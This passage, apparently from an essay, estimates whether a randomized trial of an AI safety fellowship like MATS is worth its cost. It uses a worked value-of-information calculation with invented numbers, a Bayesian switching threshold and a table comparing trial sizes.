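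Programs can still randomize what the strongest fellows receive after admission, such as an extension or extra research management, but a trial probably could not ethically deny them a place. A disappointing result among applicants near the cutoff would be a reason not to add places, but it would not show that the program doesn't help its strongest fellows.

### What the information is worth

A trial is worth paying for if it might change a decision. Suppose a funder spends $5 million a year on a fellowship and believes there is a 30% chance that the fellowship is worth half as much as the best alternative use of the money, and a 70% chance that it is worth 1.5 times as much. (All of these numbers are invented.) The alternative is worth $5 million, and the fellowship is worth

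0.3 × $2.5 million + 0.7 × $7.5 million = $6 million

so the funder should keep paying for it. If she knew the truth, she would switch to the alternative whenever the fellowship was the weaker choice, and her money would do

0.3 × $5 million + 0.7 × $7.5 million = $6.75 million

worth of good. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth $0.75 million a year, and no trial can be worth more than that to her.

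A real trial is worth less because it can mislead. Suppose, as before, that the fellowship breaks even if it raises the share of people in safety jobs by 10 points, so the weak case is an effect of 5 points and the strong case is 15. A wrong choice costs $2.5 million either way, so she should switch once the weak case becomes more likely than the strong one. By Bayes' rule, that happens when the trial's estimate is below

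10 − SE² × ln(0.7/0.3) / 10

where SE is the standard error in percentage points. One MATS-sized draw has a standard error of 9, so she should switch only if the estimate is below about 3 points. In the weak case, there is a 42% chance of such an estimate, and switching gains $2.5 million. In the strong case, there is a 9.4% chance of one, and switching loses $2.5 million.

| Trial | Switch if the estimate is below | Value per year |
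| --- | --- | --- |
| One draw (123 people) | 3 points | $0.15 million |
| Four draws (492 people) | 8 points | $0.46 million |
| Perfect knowledge | 10 points | $0.75 million |

The trial's main cost comes from changing who gets in. If a quarter of the fellows in a $5 million program benefit a tenth less than the people they replaced, each round loses about $125,000. Looking up careers adds a few thousand dollars. On these numbers, a trial with either one draw or four would pay for itself only if the funder kept spending for at least a little over a year after the results.

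The answer also depends heavily on how sure she is. If she starts out 95% confident that the fellowship is the strong case, perfect knowledge is worth only $0.125 million a year. A single draw is then worth almost nothing, because she would switch only if the estimate were below −14 points. A director that confident has little reason of her own to run a trial, so a funder with more doubts may have to ask for one and pay for it.
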